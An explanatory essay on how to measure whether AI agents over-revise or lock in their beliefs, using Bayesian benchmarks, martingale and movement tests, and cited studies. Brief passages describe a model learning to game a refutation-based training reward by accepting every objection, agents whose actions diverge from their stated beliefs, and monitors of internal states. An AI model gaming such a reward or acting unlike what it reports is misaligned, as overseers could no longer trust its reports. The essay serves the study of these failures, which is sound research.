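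In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared actual with warranted changes in probability, using fairly small models trained only to predict text. In one example, they measured how far the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised a model's probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They calculated the warranted change from the probabilities the model gave that sentence when the speaker was an Austen fan and when the speaker was a Shakespeare fan. The models they list made about 30 to 50 per cent of the warranted change. The researchers could not fully explain the shortfall, which may partly reflect how improbable the sentences were as text.

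The reported correlation between warranted and actual changes reached 0.74. Correlation alone is a poor test for lock-in, since an agent that always made 13 per cent of the warranted change would have a correlation of 1.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average share. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An agent with both faults could average 100 per cent, so the experimenter should score weak and strong findings separately.

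The size of a change in confidence means little unless we know how large a change the evidence warranted. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence raised the odds of the true answer by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning, but only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 may have been too hard to persuade, or it may already have known some of what the evidence reported, in which case a smaller change was warranted.

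The experimenter must also allow for findings that overlap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a correction that multiplies each finding's log likelihood ratio by a number below 1. If the right multiplier for the shop's three findings were 0.5, the probability of the release should fall only to 0.31. The agent that reported 0.6 would then have made 27 per cent of the warranted change, rather than 13 per cent.

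### What the notes allow an agent to conclude

How much a long-running agent should revise its belief depends on what its notes preserved. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) works out what a Bayesian should believe after inheriting a full record, a summary or a bare statement. A summary that gives the counts is as useful as the full record, but a bare percentage is less useful because the right response to it depends on how much the reader should trust its source.

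Suppose the notes say that 80 per cent of test orders disappeared at the new checkout. A new session runs ten more tests, and only two orders disappear. The table shows the results of the paper's method, assuming that every loss rate was equally likely before the first test.

| What the notes say | Probability that the next order disappears, before the new tests | After the new tests |
|---|---|---|
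| 8 of 10 test orders disappeared | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 800 of 1,000 test orders disappeared | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| "80 per cent disappear", from a source with a 90 per cent chance of being right and otherwise uninformative | 0.77 | 0.25 |

An agent that reports 0.79 after the new tests is right if its notes recorded a thousand earlier tests, but locked in if they recorded ten. In the last row, the new tests make it almost certain that the source was wrong, so the agent should disregard the old figure. Experimenters should therefore include the counts when they write notes for a test, because otherwise there will be no agreed answer to score against.

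### Distance from a Bayesian reference

Log-odds compare two hypotheses at a time. To score a whole list at once, an experimenter can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct probabilities and the agent's:

KL divergence = sum over the hypotheses of P(correct) × log2(P(correct) / P(agent))

The result is in bits and is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is 0.87 bits for the agent that reported 0.6 when the correct probability was 0.08.

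Filbry and colleagues used this measure in *From Prompts to Posteriors* to compare models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The measure penalises an agent most for nearly ruling out a hypothesis that is still plausible, which the researchers consider worse in science than keeping a false hypothesis too long. A probability of zero would make the divergence infinite, so they replace very small probabilities with one in a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave zero to a protein that should have had 0.16, which adds about 2.8 bits even after this replacement. Giving 0.16 to a protein that should have had almost nothing would add only about 0.25 bits.

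The divergence measures the size of an error but not its direction. The next table shows the scores for two mistakes the shop's agent could make after reading the order log, if it starts from its original priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Agent's response to the log | Release | Disk | Payment partner | KL divergence | Share of warranted change, release against disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0 bits | 100% |
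| Doubts the timestamps without checking | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.30 bits | 14% |
| Forgets its priors | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.27 bits | 143% |

The two mistakes, one lock-in and the other over-revision, have similar divergences, so a developer who saw only the divergence would not know which to correct.

### Whether the next change is predictable

In most real investigations, nobody knows the correct likelihoods. An experimenter can still use the martingale property of rational belief. A rational agent can expect its probability for a hypothesis to change, but the changes it expects must average out to zero. If it expected the probability to fall on average, it should already have lowered it.

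The order log illustrates this. Before opening it, the agent gives the release hypothesis a probability of 0.6. There is a 0.26 chance that the log will show an early start, which would lower that probability to 0.23, and a 0.74 chance that it won't, which would raise it to 0.73. The average is exactly where the agent started:

0.26 × 0.23 + 0.74 × 0.73 = 0.60

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collected many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fitted a straight line:

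change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

For a rational agent, the slope M should be zero apart from chance variation. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back from the extremes.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each stage, so the results depend on a model's labels, as Ríos-García and colleagues' results did. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. With a slope of 0.10, a belief that starts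 at 0.8 moves on average 0.05 further upwards in one step than one that starts at 0.3.

On the forecasting questions, larger slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts. Instructions to think critically barely reduced the average slope across all the experiments, from 0.075 to 0.072. However, the study mostly measured how a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, and the models did not search for new evidence.

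### Movement without progress

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the same property but look at how far beliefs travel. A rational reasoner who changes its mind a lot should, on average, become more certain as a result. For a yes-or-no question they define:

movement = sum of the squared changes in probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

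uncertainty reduction = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

Movement and uncertainty reduction are provably equal on average for a Bayesian whose prior is correct, whatever kind of evidence arrives. When the shop's agent opens the order log, for example, both have an expected value of about 0.048.

Suppose an agent's probability for the release goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.7. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Uncertainty falls by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21, so the agent has changed its mind repeatedly but learned little.

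If this happened in many investigations, the agent would probably be over-revising. One sequence is weak evidence of that, because sound evidence sometimes points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a rational reasoner who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, total movement exceeds about 2.07 in at most 5 per cent of cases. The 0.34 here is far below that.

When the test was applied to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 political events, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20 per cent on average. Some forecasters consistently showed more movement than others, which suggests that the measure captures a lasting habit.

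### When these tests mislead

The two tests can miss the simplest kind of lock-in. An agent that ignores evidence and reports 0.7 every time shows no movement, no uncertainty reduction and no predictable change, so it passes both. Adding the true answer to the end of each sequence may not expose it either. If its hypothesis is right in seven cases out of ten, the final jump from 0.7 to 1 or 0 gives an average movement of 0.21, which equals its initial uncertainty. To catch this agent, an experimenter needs a finding whose strength is known.

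Mild clinging to a belief is also hard to detect. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a reasoner that gave its previous belief a quarter too much weight had a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction of 0.90, close to the ideal of 1, while one that gave it a quarter too little had a ratio of 2.44. The test is therefore much better at finding agents that forget old evidence than agents that overvalue it.

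Both tests also need many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the total movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in probability, is at least 3. An agent that changes its probability by 0.1 each time would need 300 changes to reach that total.

A test for lock-in can easily violate the requirement for correct priors. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 cases in which early evidence always points to the wrong cause. A rational agent starts each case with 0.8 confidence in that cause, then drops it when strong evidence arrives. Its confidence falls predictably, so both tests would suggest over-reaction. For a fair result, the hypotheses that agents hold at 0.8 must be right in about 80 of the 100 cases. The late-refutation designs don't need this balance if the experimenter knows the likelihoods, because they compare each change in confidence with the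 evidence that caused it.

### Over-reaction in biochemistry

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to agents that received real experimental results. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks such as finding the combination of ingredients and conditions that made a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in existing data. The models already knew a good deal of chemistry, so they might be expected to favour that knowledge over a few noisy results.

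The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination. The researchers also estimated beliefs from the models' actions, using how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. Across 13,484 reasoning traces, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

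Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent seem to over-react. If one reading is too high by chance, the belief appears to jump and then fall back, which adds movement and makes the regression slope negative. Akke and colleagues used this pattern of opposite errors to estimate the extra movement and subtract it. To correct the slope, they used each belief's previous reading, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change they were measuring. In simulations of a rational agent, these corrections removed the false signs of over-reaction.

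After the corrections, all five models still showed excess movement and a negative slope, even when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models gave too much weight to new data rather than to their prior knowledge.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the models' first beliefs were too confident, so large corrections were appropriate. The researchers found signs of overconfidence in the estimated beliefs, but they could not tell how much came from the models and how much from the model that read their reasoning.

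The opposite result from He and colleagues doesn't necessarily conflict with this one, because their models were mainly developing an existing view, while Akke and colleagues' models received new data each round. Gemma also stuck with its answer when that answer was visible and it received no new information, but gave too much weight to criticism when the answer was hidden. A single stubbornness score would hide this difference between situations.

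### Stated beliefs and acted-on beliefs

Akke and colleagues estimated beliefs from actions because language models may not put everything they believe into words, citing *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). These estimates agreed well overall with those drawn from the model's reasoning, but in 35 per cent of batches the model left out at least one option that it had given the highest probability in its reasoning. The agreement may also be overstated, because the reasoning often included the final choices.

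In the same study, how strongly a reasoning model said it wanted to explore did not correlate with how new its proposals were. The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces and usually tried some of the options they had said they would explore, but they kept proposing combinations close to ones they had already tested. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate changed nothing.

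When the researchers removed the list of past results and let agents use those results only through a statistical tool, the agents chose much less familiar combinations. An agent can therefore revise its beliefs too readily and still search too narrowly. A score based only on its stated probabilities would not show that its search was too narrow.

Actions are not a perfect guide to belief either. If the shop's agent gives the disk a probability of 0.1 but tests it first, it may be doing so because the test is quick. To measure belief more directly, the experimenter can offer a choice that should depend only on which cause the agent thinks is more probable. For example, the owner could approve either the repair or a new disk, at the same price and with no chance to try the other. An agent that says the disk is more probable but chooses the repair is not acting on its stated belief.

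The two scores also suggest different remedies. An agent that still reports 0.7 after a strong refutation needs help interpreting evidence, while one that reports 0.1 but continues the repair may need a stopping rule.

### Why stable behaviour is not lock-in

It may be possible to detect lock-in while an agent is still working, without asking it anything, by measuring how similar the model's internal states are across repeated runs. Mehta and Datta measured this similarity in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 70B, searched for facts to answer 100 questions, ten times each, and they compared its runs at the fourth step.

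Greater similarity went with less variation in run length (r = −0.35). Using three partial runs of a question, a monitor could predict whether the agent's behaviour on it would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it would correctly rank a stable question against a variable one 81 per cent of the time. The figure seems to come from a version of the task that left out the middle 60 per cent of questions, which makes prediction easier.

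Much of the association arose because runs that found similar text had similar internal states and behaved alike. Text similarity predicted stable behaviour better (r = −0.63), and the internal states added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for it. The association disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

Internal similarity also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped.

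Neither stability nor variation is therefore evidence of whether an agent is open to revising its hypothesis. To establish lock-in, an experimenter would need to see an agent reject a correction, which Mehta and Datta never observed. Their monitor could still help select investigations for review. Someone would then have to show the agent a strong contrary finding and measure its response.

### Four possible results

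The table below sorts the agent's possible responses to the late-evidence test, which starts with a probability of 0.8 for the release hypothesis. The weak finding favours the disk hypothesis by 1.5 to 1, and the strong finding favours it by 40 to 1.

| Result | Finding | Correct probability for the release | Agent's probability | Share of warranted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | Weak | 0.73 | 0.75 | 71% |
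| Over-revision | Weak | 0.73 | 0.30 | 551% |
| Lock-in | Strong | 0.09 | 0.70 | 15% |
| Justified revision | Strong | 0.09 | 0.10 | 97% |

The table leaves out the true cause of the losses because an agent can respond correctly to misleading evidence. The experimenter also has to decide in advance how far the agent's probability can be from the correct figure. For weak findings, the share is too sensitive to small errors to use alone. If the agent rounded 0.73 to 0.70, its share would be 133 per cent, despite almost no error. A reasonable rule would count a result as a failure only if the agent's probability was also wrong by at least 0.1, for example.

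A test that used only strong refutations would cover only the bottom two rows, so an agent could pass by accepting every objection. If a developer used the score as a training reward, the model could learn to do that. The training would also reinforce the over-reaction to criticism that models like Gemma already show.

If the test includes equal numbers of weak and strong findings, an agent gains no advantage by always revising its hypothesis or by never revising it, because either approach would be right half the time. The score should penalise revisions that are too large or too small, and some of the objections should contain no evidence.

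For example, the payment partner might write to the shop's agent, "Our systems are working normally." A partner that believed this would write the same thing whether or not its systems were at fault, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agent should hardly change its mind. An agent trained only to accept refutations might clear the partner anyway, which would let anyone divert its investigation just by objecting.
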